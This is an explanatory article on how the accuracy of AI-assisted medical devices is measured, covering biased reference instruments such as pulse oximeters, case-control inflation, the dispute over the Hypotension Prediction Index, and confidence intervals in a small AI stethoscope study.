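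An average can also hide a bias that varies with the patient's level. To check for this, investigators plot each difference against the average of the two readings. In a study of 1,085 adults in Milan, the same app's HbA1c estimates were too low overall, and the errors were largest in people with levels in the diabetic range, according to InternetUA's *Чи може смартфон вимірювати рівень цукру в крові* (2026). A falsely low reading matters most for these people.

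An imperfect instrument also affects Bland and Altman's method, because the differences between paired readings include the instrument's errors as well as the device's. If the instrument gives scattered readings, even a perfect device will have wide limits of agreement. Measuring each patient twice with each tool helps to show which one causes the scatter, but it won't reveal a consistent bias in the instrument.

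### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Pulse oximeters have a bias of this kind. An oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Darker skin absorbs some of that light. Researchers first reported problems in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic. They took 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients and compared them with oxygen saturation in arterial blood. They measured skin tone with a light meter, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a rough substitute.

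On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. This small difference had a large effect on diagnosis. Under the home scheme, patients were to seek help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or below, the share with a reading above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, depending on the oximeter model.

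A small shift can do this because many of these patients are close to the threshold. If readings for people with a true saturation of 92% scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of the readings will be above 94%. With an upward bias of 1.5 points, 40% will be. Yet the root mean square error, which regulators use to judge oximeters, rises only from 2.0 to 2.5. Martin and colleagues found that neither this measure nor the average bias adequately reflected the differences in missed cases. Their patients were all on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home.

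Suppose a company validates an AI-assisted wristband against one of these oximeters. If the wristband is accurate for everyone, it will appear to read too low in people with darker skin. If engineers trained it on oximeter readings, it will probably have learned the oximeters' bias, and an analysis by skin colour will show no problem. Only a comparison with arterial blood would distinguish the accurate wristband from the biased one.

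The bias can also affect a reference standard that combines several measurements. Sleep clinics often grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly falters at night, by counting only disturbances that lower the oximeter reading by at least 4%. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes an analysis of two large groups of Americans. The share of breathing disturbances that met this criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. A measure based on heart rate showed no comparable gap. Any AI device trained on or tested against the oxygen-based score will therefore tend to underrate the disease in Black patients.

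*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (2025) does not necessarily contradict this, because it examined what happens when clinics use a 4% criterion instead of a 3% one. Both criteria depend on the oximeter, so the comparison could miss an error common to both.

The FDA issued draft guidance on testing oximeters in January 2025, which will replace its 2013 version once final, according to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*.

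### Later outcomes as the reference standard

The sleep researchers also compared the two severity scores with patients' later outcomes. Among Black participants, the heart-rate score was significantly associated with cardiovascular events or death in both groups, while the oxygen-based scores were not. This is some evidence for the heart-rate score, but finding a significant association for one score and not the other doesn't prove that the two differ.

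Outcomes such as death or stroke are useful as a reference standard because they don't depend on the conventional instrument, though they introduce other errors. The FDA's guidance allows clinical follow-up to form part of a reference standard.

When a device is judged by whether patients later have heart attacks, its apparent accuracy depends on the length of follow-up. Suppose it correctly identifies 100 people with a narrowed artery, and each year 5% of those who haven't yet had a heart attack have one. After one year, five of the 100 warnings look correct. After ten years, about 40 do. Longer follow-up isn't always better, because some people will develop the disease after the test and be wrongly counted as cases the device missed.

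Investigators also lose track of some patients before the study ends. If 40 patients have strokes and the device had flagged 30 of them, its sensitivity is 75%. But if 15 of the flagged stroke patients went to other hospitals and their strokes were never recorded in the study, the investigators would calculate 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. Such losses are rarely random, since very ill people find it hardest to return for a check-up, so they can bias the estimate as well as make it less precise. National registers of deaths and hospital admissions can fill many of the gaps.

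The most awkward problem is that treatment can prevent the strokes a device predicts, which makes the device look less accurate. For example, a device might flag 100 people, 40 of whom would have a stroke if untreated, and clear 900, of whom 10 will have one. Its sensitivity for future strokes is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of their strokes, investigators will see 20 strokes among the flagged and 10 among the cleared, and calculate a sensitivity of 67%. The share of flagged patients who have a stroke will also fall, from 40% to 20%. If treatment prevented all the strokes among flagged patients, the measured sensitivity would be zero.

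Investigators can avoid part of this problem by hiding the device's results from doctors during the study. Doctors may still find and treat the disease by other means, however, and withholding the results is hard to justify if the device detects something dangerous and treatable. A randomised trial avoids the problem altogether because it doesn't score each warning as right or wrong.

### Whether the accepted instrument is still the fair comparison

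Some would say these requirements are too strict for a device that is only meant to replace an old instrument, and that it should only have to match current practice. Doctors already base decisions on the old instrument's readings, including the wrong ones. The linked-evidence argument also applies, since a device that reproduces cuff readings will identify the kind of people who took part in trials of blood pressure drugs. On this view, a higher standard would keep a cheaper or more convenient tool off the market for faults the old one shares.

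US regulation partly reflects this argument. Biswas notes in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* that a 510(k) study comparing a device with its predicate may or may not include a clinical reference standard.

The argument works well if agreement is very high and the instrument's own accuracy is known. Suppose a device agrees with the instrument in the first example on 209 of its 220 positives and 764 of its 780 negatives. The device's sensitivity is 84.5% and its specificity 93% if it is wrong in all 27 disagreements, and 98% and 96% if it is right in all of them. A hospital satisfied with the instrument's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might accept that range for a much cheaper device.

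The conventional instrument is a poor yardstick for a device that is better than it. If the rule requires 90% positive agreement with the instrument, a perfect device with 82% agreement would fail, while an exact copy of the instrument would pass. A maker who wants to claim superiority therefore needs a different reference standard.

Small losses can also accumulate if each new device only has to match the last. If each of five successive devices misses 5% of the cases its predecessor caught, and finds no new ones, the fifth will catch only 77% of the cases the original instrument caught.

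The strongest objection to using the conventional instrument as a yardstick concerns patients for whom it is already unreliable. A new oximeter that agrees perfectly with an old one is a fair replacement from the manufacturer's point of view, but it repeats the old one's errors in patients with dark skin. A comparison with arterial blood would have exposed those errors.

The supporters are right that the old instrument belongs in the study, because a hospital needs to know what it would gain or lose by switching. But where a better reference standard exists, the old instrument should be the comparator, as the general practitioners were in the stethoscope study. If giving everyone the better test is too expensive, the investigators can give it only to the patients on whom the two tools disagree and to a random sample of the rest.

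## How the choice of controls can inflate accuracy

Even with a flawless reference standard, a study can overstate a device's accuracy if investigators test it on people who are unusually easy to tell apart. Patients with severe disease and healthy volunteers are the easiest to tell apart, and doctors rarely need a device to do it. They need one for patients with vague symptoms, some of whom have mild disease and some a different illness that produces a similar signal.

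### Spectrum effects

Suppose a device looks for heart failure, and the chance that it flags someone depends on how ill she is and what else is wrong with her:

| Group | Share the device flags | Share of the clinic's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe heart failure | 90% | 20% of those with heart failure |
| Moderate heart failure | 80% | 30% of those with heart failure |
| Mild heart failure | 60% | 50% of those with heart failure |
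| Another illness with similar symptoms | 15% | 50% of those without heart failure |
| Healthy | 5% | 50% of those without heart failure |

Investigators who compare the severe cases with healthy people will measure a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among the clinic's own patients, the same device has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 90%.

Researchers call this a spectrum effect. Unlike the prevalence effect described earlier, it changes sensitivity and specificity, because both depend on the mix of patients within each group.

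Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) described the problem in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, after asking why so many tests had disappointed doctors following early enthusiasm. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that at first seemed to identify almost everyone with colon cancer. The early patients mostly had advanced cancer. When researchers tried the test more widely, it missed many people with smaller tumours and flagged many people who had other bowel diseases. Ransohoff and Feinstein wanted studies to include patients with every severity of the disease, and controls whose conditions a doctor could plausibly confuse with it.

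### How much case-control studies inflate accuracy

Two reviews tried to measure the inflation by comparing studies of the same test that had used different designs. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)].

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies. Diagnostic odds ratios were three times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in case-control studies as in studies of patients whom doctors would ordinarily have tested. *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies and found odds ratios 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy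 controls.

A threefold inflation of the diagnostic odds ratio raises the more familiar measures by much less. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 87% each. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC would rise from 0.88 to 0.95, which is still enough to make an ordinary device look outstanding.

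The 4.9 estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37.3. The studies in both reviews also differed in ways other than their design, and they predate today's AI devices. Dividing a new device's odds ratio by three therefore can't be relied on to give its true accuracy. The reviews do support the view that the choice of controls can inflate accuracy, at least for the extreme comparison.

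Patient selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found odds ratios about half as high in studies that enrolled patients whom a doctor had referred for the test as in studies that enrolled patients based on their symptoms. Doctors had probably already settled the easy cases without the test.

### Verification bias

Investigators may enroll the right patients but give the reference standard to only some of them. This is common when the reference standard is expensive or unpleasant. For example, doctors are reluctant to order a biopsy for someone whose test was negative.

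For example, a device with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. Everyone it flags has the reference standard, but only one in ten of those it clears does, and the investigators leave out the rest:

| | Everyone has the reference standard | Only one in ten cleared patients has it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with disease | 70 | 70 |
| Flagged, without disease | 90 | 90 |
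| Cleared, with disease | 30 | 3 |
| Cleared, without disease | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

Sensitivity looks far too high because 27 of the 30 missed cases are missing from the table, while specificity looks far too low because most of the correctly cleared people are also missing. A manufacturer that quoted only the sensitivity would overstate how well its device detects disease.

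The investigators can recover the true figures by multiplying the 3 and the 81 by ten if they chose the one in ten at random, but not if doctors chose them, perhaps because the patients looked ill despite a negative result.

Some investigators instead give the cleared patients a cheaper check, such as a follow-up phone call. If that check finds only half of the 30 missed cases, the measured sensitivity is 70 ÷ 85, or 82%. Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 2.2 times as high in studies that used different reference standards for positive and negative results as in studies that used a single standard.

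Studies of old hospital records have a related problem. Carter and colleagues could test the AI electrocardiogram only on patients whose doctors had ordered an echocardiogram. Healthy people seldom get one, so the software may well raise fewer false alarms in the general population than it did in their study.

### COVID-19 X-rays and children's lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained software to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. They needed control images quickly, and a popular source was a public collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five. The COVID-19 images came mostly from adults.

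A child's chest looks different from an adult's on an X-ray, whatever the state of the lungs. If every control is a small child and every case is an adult, software that measures only the size of the ribcage will have an AUC of 1 but would be useless in a clinic for adults. Testing the software on held-out images doesn't reveal the problem, because the controls in that set are children too.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) criticised the use of these controls. They reviewed 62 studies of chest X-rays and CT scans in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Age was only one possible shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) showed that such models also used features like text markers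 on the image and the patient's position, and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The controls in the X-ray studies were visibly wrong on inspection. A subtler case, which has been disputed for years, involves a monitor used in operating theatres.

Patients under anaesthesia often develop low blood pressure, which is associated with damage to the kidneys and heart. Anaesthetists watch the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and usually try to keep it at 65 mmHg or above. Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to warn them before MAP falls. Its machine-learning software analyses the shape of the pressure wave and displays a number from 0 to 100. The monitor sounds an alarm at 85.

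Hatib and colleagues (2018) introduced the index in *Machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension based on high-fidelity arterial pressure waveform analysis*. They screened more than 2.6 million combinations of features and kept 23. In external validation, the index predicted hypotension (a MAP below 65 mmHg for at least a minute) five minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.95.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection*, became suspicious of the ROC curve because it rose straight up the left-hand edge to a sensitivity of more than 60% with almost no false positives. At that threshold, the index would almost never be wrong when it predicted hypotension. That seemed implausible in an operating theatre, where blood pressure also depends on what the surgeon does next.

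#### How the missing readings made prediction easy

They found a likely explanation in how the developers chose their data. For each hypotensive event, the developers took a reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was at that point. For each non-event, they took a reading from the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75 and which was at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension.

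So a non-event reading could never be 75 or lower. If a patient's MAP is 70 on 100 occasions, it might drop below 65 within a few minutes on 25 of them and recover on the other 75. The selection rule keeps the 25 and throws out the 75. In the study data, a pressure of 70 is then always followed by hypotension, although an anaesthetist would see this only a quarter of the time. Software can achieve perfect specificity on such data by predicting hypotension whenever the current pressure is below 75. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the non-events, which would let a model predict hypotension for every patient under 60 and always be right.

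They illustrated the effect with simulated blood pressures, in which patients heading for hypotension had somewhat lower readings on average than the others. Current pressure was at first a mediocre predictor, with an AUC of about 0.75. When they deleted the non-event readings below 75, the AUC rose to 0.93 and the curve took on the same odd shape as the published one. The simulation shows that the selection rule alone could produce such a curve. It doesn't prove that the index benefited in this way, because the data were invented and the company's algorithm is secret.

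The same rule also applied to the training data. If low pressure always preceded hypotension in those data, other features of the pressure wave would have added little to the software's predictions during training. Enevoldsen and Vistisen speculate that the rule therefore removed most of the value these features could have had.

#### A weak rival

Hatib and colleagues compared the index with a simpler predictor, the change in MAP over the previous few minutes. Enevoldsen and Vistisen object that this change is a poor predictor. A fall from 100 to 90 mmHg is the same change as a fall from 80 to 70 mmHg, but only the second should worry an anaesthetist much. The obvious comparison was with current MAP, which is already on the monitor.

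A device's apparent advantage can depend heavily on what it is compared with. In *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension during Noncardiac* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024), a study of 100 surgical patients, the index had an AUC of 0.89 for predicting hypotension within five minutes. The AUC was 0.66 for the change in blood pressure and 0.88 for the current blood pressure, so the index's advantage was 0.23 over the first and 0.01 over the second.

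Later validation studies mostly did not settle the question. Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of eight, one of which Vistisen had co-written. Three used the original selection rule, and another three had similarly skewed curves but did not report how the non-events were chosen. Only one of the eight compared the index with current blood pressure. The index had the higher AUC, 0.926 against 0.807, but only its curve was skewed, and nothing in the published methods explained why. Ranucci and colleagues avoided the selection rule and found an AUC of 0.77, though with only 77 hypotensive events.

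### The company's reanalysis

In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from nine earlier studies, with 2,022 patients and more than four million readings. Four of the investigators were Edwards employees when the work began, and most of the others had received money from the company.

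They analysed the data in two ways. The "backwards" analysis repeated the original case-control method. In the "forwards" analysis, they took every usable reading outside a hypotensive episode, whatever the pressure, and checked whether hypotension followed within 5, 10 or 15 minutes. This is closer to what an anaesthetist does. For patients with a pressure line in an artery, the AUCs were:

| Minutes ahead | Index, backwards | Index, forwards | Current pressure, forwards |
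|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues concluded that the index still predicts hypotension very well, and judged by the AUC, they are right. The AUC at five minutes fell by 0.034, much less than in Enevoldsen and Vistisen's simulation. But at almost the same sensitivity, specificity fell from 95% to 84%, so false alarms rose from 5% to 16% of non-events. The current blood pressure predicted hypotension at least as well as the index at all three intervals.

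The forwards analysis may overstate the accuracy of both predictors too. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, a study in intensive care, warns that consecutive readings are nearly identical. If an alarm lasts ten minutes before a single hypotensive event, an analysis of readings taken every 20 seconds counts it as about 30 correct predictions. Long periods without hypotension likewise add thousands of negatives that are easy to classify.

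The original method could also lead users to choose the wrong threshold. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* used a forwards analysis and found that an index value of 90 gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity. Earlier studies had put the best value between 22 and 41. The different type of analysis may explain the gap. If every non-event comes from a patient with comfortably high blood pressure, a low threshold can separate the groups. A hospital that set its alarm at 30 would probably get many false alarms.

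### How closely the index follows blood pressure

The similar AUCs are less surprising given how closely the index tracks the current pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two in 100 surgical patients, so sorting the readings from highest to lowest pressure gives almost the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest index. Because the AUC depends only on order, two measures that agree this closely will usually have similar AUCs.

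Davies and colleagues report a weaker relationship in their own data, where current pressure explained 77% of the variation in the index. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 77% measures how well a straight line fits, while a rank correlation allows for a curve. The index can't go below 0 or above 100, so it flattens out at both ends.

### Alarm against alarm in Amsterdam

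Anaesthetists respond to alarms, so comparing alarms is more useful to them than comparing AUCs. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared alarms using recordings from 91 patients at an Amsterdam hospital, who had 448 hypotensive events in total. The clinicians hadn't seen the index during surgery. Three of the researchers had also worked on the company's reanalysis, so the study did not come from the index's usual critics.

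The monitor sounds an alarm as soon as the index reaches 85 and displays a pop-up if the index stays there for 40 seconds. Rellum and colleagues compared both alerts with plain pressure alarms, and counted an alert as correct only if it continued until hypotension began.

| Alert | PPV | Hypotensive events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more, instant | 30.6% | 1.1% |
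| Pressure below 72, instant | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

A reader who saw only the pop-up and the instant pressure alarm would think that the index was twice as good. Most of that advantage comes from the 40-second wait, which filters out brief dips. Applying the same wait to the plain alarm raised its PPV to 50.2%, and it gave the same amount of warning as the index. (That wasn't much. On average, the pop-up appeared 2.6 minutes before hypotension.)

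The index's PPV is still about five percentage points higher. The published confidence intervals extend only 0.2 points either side of each PPV, which seems far too narrow for 448 events in 91 patients, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

Rellum and colleagues prefer the pop-up to hospitals' current pressure alarms because ordinary monitors don't offer the 40-second delay. That is a fair reason to prefer the product, but a delay setting doesn't require machine learning.

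Mulder and colleagues found similar results for instant alarms in 100 patients, with a PPV of 31.9% for the index and 32.9% for a pressure alarm at 72. Michard and colleagues report other estimates for the index ranging from 13% to 62%. They consider the 62% fairer because that study hid the index from clinicians, so they could not act on a correct alert and make it look like a false alarm. However, the clinicians could still see the pressure falling and treat it.

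### The defenders' case

Davies and colleagues reject the claim that the index just restates blood pressure. They write that MAP isn't one of its 23 features, and that at a pressure of 75 the index can be anything from 7 to 98, so it can't have learned that low pressure always leads to hypotension. This spread shows that the index isn't an exact copy of pressure, but extremes are weak evidence about typical readings, and 75 is at the edge of the range in dispute. Michard and colleagues cite studies in which the index exceeded 85 as soon as the pressure had fallen to between 71 and 73.

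They also defend leaving out pressures between 65 and 75 when defining events and non-events. In many areas of medicine, some patients are neither clearly ill nor clearly well, and forcing them into one category or the other adds noise. Excluding this grey zone is a reasonable way to define the outcome. Enevoldsen and Vistisen would accept an analysis that does so, provided that researchers didn't also restrict the earlier readings used to make the prediction.

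One defence is that the high AUC for current pressure is a statistical artefact. The company's researchers argue this in a conference abstract, *Assessing the statistical impact of mathematical coupling of continuous map data to predict hypotension* (Hatib, Jian and colleagues, 2024). They argue that any quantity that changes gradually will predict its own future. For example, a pressure falling to 65 has to pass through 70 and 67 first. They found equally high AUCs when they used heart rate to predict heart rate, and even when they used random series of numbers.

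The pattern is real, and an anaesthetist who sees a pressure of 67 has good reason to pay attention, even if the prediction is obvious. But the index also predicts future MAP, so it benefits from the same effect to the extent that it uses the current pressure. If a high AUC is easy to achieve on this task, the index's AUC of 0.92 is less impressive too.

Davies and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn about overtreatment. Among their patients with an arterial line, only 18% of readings of 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating all of them would mean giving drugs unnecessarily in 82% of cases. However, instant index alarms were also wrong about 70% of the time in the Amsterdam data, where the pressure alarm was only slightly worse. Better evidence for the index comes from a reclassification analysis, which counts the predictions that one measure corrects and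 subtracts those it makes wrong. It favoured the index over current pressure by 7.6% when both kinds of error had equal weight.

Finally, defenders point out that anaesthetists have always been able to see blood pressure, yet hypotension is still common. Perhaps an alarm labelled as a prediction makes people act sooner. That benefit would come from the alarm and not from its accuracy, and only a trial could show it. Trials of care guided by the index have had mixed results. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) still maintained in *CON*, a position paper, that the index was "not a validated predictor of hypotension".

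#### Trials of a simple alarm

A Dutch trial is comparing the hypotension prediction index with a simple alternative, an alarm based on mean arterial pressure. Mulder, Florax and colleagues published the protocol, *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, in early 2026. They randomise 142 surgical patients to an alarm that sounds when the index exceeds 85 or one that sounds when the pressure drops below 72. Part of the screen is covered so that clinicians don't know which alarm they are hearing. The investigators are testing whether the pressure alarm is no worse on the main outcome, which combines how far the pressure falls below 65 with how long it stays there. The sponsor is Medisch Spectrum Twente, a hospital in Enschede, according to the Dutch trial register entry *Mean arterial pressure alarm compared to hypotension prediction index in preventing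 intraoperative* (Onderzoek met Mensen, 2023).

The protocol contains no results, but Florax (2024) gives an early hint of them in her thesis, *Haemodynamics during surgery*. She states that a randomised trial found that a pressure alarm "could effectively substitute" the index, but the summary gives no figures. The Dutch version of the register entry (Onderzoek met Mensen, *Het vergelijken van een gemiddelde bloeddruk alarm met de hypotensie predictie index*, 2023) still listed the trial as recruiting in June 2025, so her thesis may cover only some of the patients.

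Researchers at National Taiwan University Hospital have set up a similar trial with 100 patients and a pressure alarm at 73. The record in Tundra Space's *Comparison Bewteen Intraoperative HPI vs. High Mean Arterial Pressure Threshold* gives a completion date of May 2026 but no results.

### When a case-control study is legitimate

Case-control studies are still a sensible first step in developing a device. If software can't distinguish severe heart failure from perfect health, its developers can abandon it after testing a hundred people instead of paying for a larger study. If it can, the result justifies only the next study.

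For rare diseases, a case-control design may be the only practical option. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, investigators who enrol everyone will need about 100,000 people to find 100 cases, whereas a case-control study could use 100 known cases and 200 controls. To limit spectrum effects, investigators should include mild cases and recruit controls from people referred for the same test who turned out not to have the disease. They can also draw matched controls from within a trial.

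A case-control study can't directly provide a predictive value, because the investigators decided how many people with the disease to include. Enevoldsen and Vistisen apply this point to both sides of the evidence on the index. The original developers reported a positive predictive value of 93.2% at one threshold, and Ranucci and colleagues reported 12.6% at another, but neither figure is the chance that a patient on the monitor is about to become hypotensive.

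By the company's own figures, the backwards analysis had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 95%, which gives a PPV of 95% when events and non-events are equal in number. If hypotension follows only 5% of readings, the PPV drops to 48%. At that same rate, the forwards analysis's sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 84% give a PPV of 22%. Adjusting for prevalence corrects only the first part of the error, from 95% to 48%. The rest comes from the choice of controls, and investigators can't correct that without data on the patients they left out.

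## What a small prospective study can show

Investigators can avoid artificial controls by running a prospective study that enrols everyone who would ordinarily have the test. If the disease is uncommon, though, most participants will be healthy, and the main result of a study of several hundred people may depend on the dozen who have the disease.

### Why the smaller group matters most

The precision of an AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, usually the people with the disease. A study with 13 diseased people and 344 healthy ones has 4,472 pairs to rank, and each diseased person appears in 344 of them. If one of the 13 has an unusually quiet heart murmur, the device could rank up to 344 pairs wrongly because of that one person.

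James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC in 1982:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₂)}

Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of people with the disease and n₂ is the number without it. Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) approximates the chance that two people with the disease both score higher than one person without it. Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A) approximates the chance that one person with the disease scores higher than two people without it.

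For an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. With 30 diseased and 60 healthy people, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.13, 0.48 and 3.46. Their sum divided by 1,800 is 0.00226, and the square root of that is 0.048. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC, so it runs from 0.76 to 0.94. Other mixtures of patients give these intervals:

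| With the disease | Without it | 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0.76 to 0.94 |
| 13 | 344 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| 13 | 100,000 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| 26 | 331 | 0.76 to 0.94 |

The study of 90 people is more precise than the study of 357. Adding almost 100,000 healthy people to the larger study does not visibly narrow its interval, but adding 13 more diseased people narrows it by almost a third.

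Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, used a simpler rule to decide which prediction tasks had enough data for comparing algorithms. They took the standard error of the AUC to be at most about 1 ÷ (2√N), where N is the size of the smaller group. With 40 people in that group, the limit is 0.079, and they excluded any clinical task with fewer than 40. The rule is cautious, since for an AUC of 0.85 with 40 diseased people and far more healthy ones, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about half that standard error.

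Their formula assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores, and its interval is symmetrical, so it can include impossible values. For an AUC of 0.95 with 13 diseased and 344 healthy people, the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.03, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. Many researchers use a bootstrap instead. They draw thousands of new samples at random from their patients, recalculate the AUC each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

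For sensitivity, the healthy people don't count at all. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d either way, investigators need roughly

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

people with the disease. The last column below shows how many people they would have to enrol if 3.6% had the disease, as in a study of 357 people with 13 cases.

| Expected sensitivity | Diseased people needed, within 10 points | Diseased people needed, within 5 points | People to enrol, within 5 points |
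|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 8,900 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 6,800 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 3,800 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

### An AI stethoscope tested on 357 patients

The study with 13 cases is the prospective stethoscope study that Moshe Rancier and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June 2021 and May 2023, they enrolled people aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease but had no diagnosed valve disease. A primary care doctor listened to each patient's heart with an ordinary stethoscope. A study coordinator then recorded the heart sounds with a digital stethoscope made by Eko Health, whose software checks recordings for murmurs.

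The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced that the device "more than doubled" the identification of moderate to severe valve disease. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | AI stethoscope | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 92.3% | 46.2% |
| Exact 95% confidence interval | 64.0% to 99.8% | 19.2% to 74.9% |
| False alarms, of 344 | 45 | 15 |
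| Specificity | 86.9% | 95.6% |

(Twelve is exactly double six.)

With so few patients, the usual approximation for a confidence interval breaks down. For the AI stethoscope's sensitivity, it gives 78% to 107%. The exact method uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the sensitivity at which a device would find 12 or more of 13 cases only 2.5% of the time:

13 × 0.64¹² × 0.36 + 0.64¹³ = 0.022 + 0.003 = 0.025.

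So the result is compatible with a device that misses more than a third of cases, and also with one that misses almost none.

#### Testing the same patients twice

Rancier and colleagues compared the two sensitivities with Fisher's exact test and reported a P value of 0.01, although a two-sided test on 12 of 13 against 6 of 13 gives 0.03. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally sensitive. Fisher's test is meant for independent groups, but the doctors and the software examined the same 13 people.

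A paired test uses only the patients on whom the two methods disagreed. If neither method is more sensitive, each of those patients is equally likely to favour one or the other, like the toss of a coin. The totals allow two possibilities, depending on whether the doctors found the one case that the software missed:

| | Doctors also missed it | Doctors found it |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the case | 6 | 5 |
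| Only the software found it | 6 | 7 |
| Only the doctors found it | 0 | 1 |
| Neither found it | 1 | 0 |
| Two-sided P value | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In the first column, all six disagreements favour the software, and the chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (½)⁶, or 0.03. In the second column, seven of eight do, and the corresponding probability is 0.07. Whether the result passes the conventional 5% threshold therefore depends on one patient. Either result is still evidence that the software is more sensitive than the doctors, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

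Paired tests are not generally harder to pass. In the British stethoscope study by McDonald and colleagues, 160 of the test patients had significant valve disease. The algorithm alone detected 26 of them and the general practitioners alone detected 10, according to the study's supplement. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for larger samples, compares those two numbers:

(|26 − 10| − 1)² ÷ (26 + 10) = 6.25.

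This is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, and P is about 0.01. If McDonald and colleagues had ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of results as independent, P would have been 0.06, which is not significant at that level.

The extra false alarms in the American study are much better established than the extra cases, because the evidence for them comes from 344 people. The software raised 30 more false alarms than the doctors, or five for each extra case it found. A paired test gives a P value below 0.001 for the difference in false alarms, however much the two sets overlapped. Many doctors would accept this ratio because the next step is an ultrasound scan, but the true ratio could be considerably worse if the software's advantage in sensitivity is smaller than it looks.

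#### What counted as a case

The reference standard combined echocardiography with a judgement about whether a murmur was audible. Outside experts made that judgement by listening to the digital recordings, according to *Real World Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, presented by Rancier, Israel and colleagues in 2023, which appears to be an earlier account of the same study. The sensitivities therefore apply to valve disease with a murmur that experts could hear on the recording.

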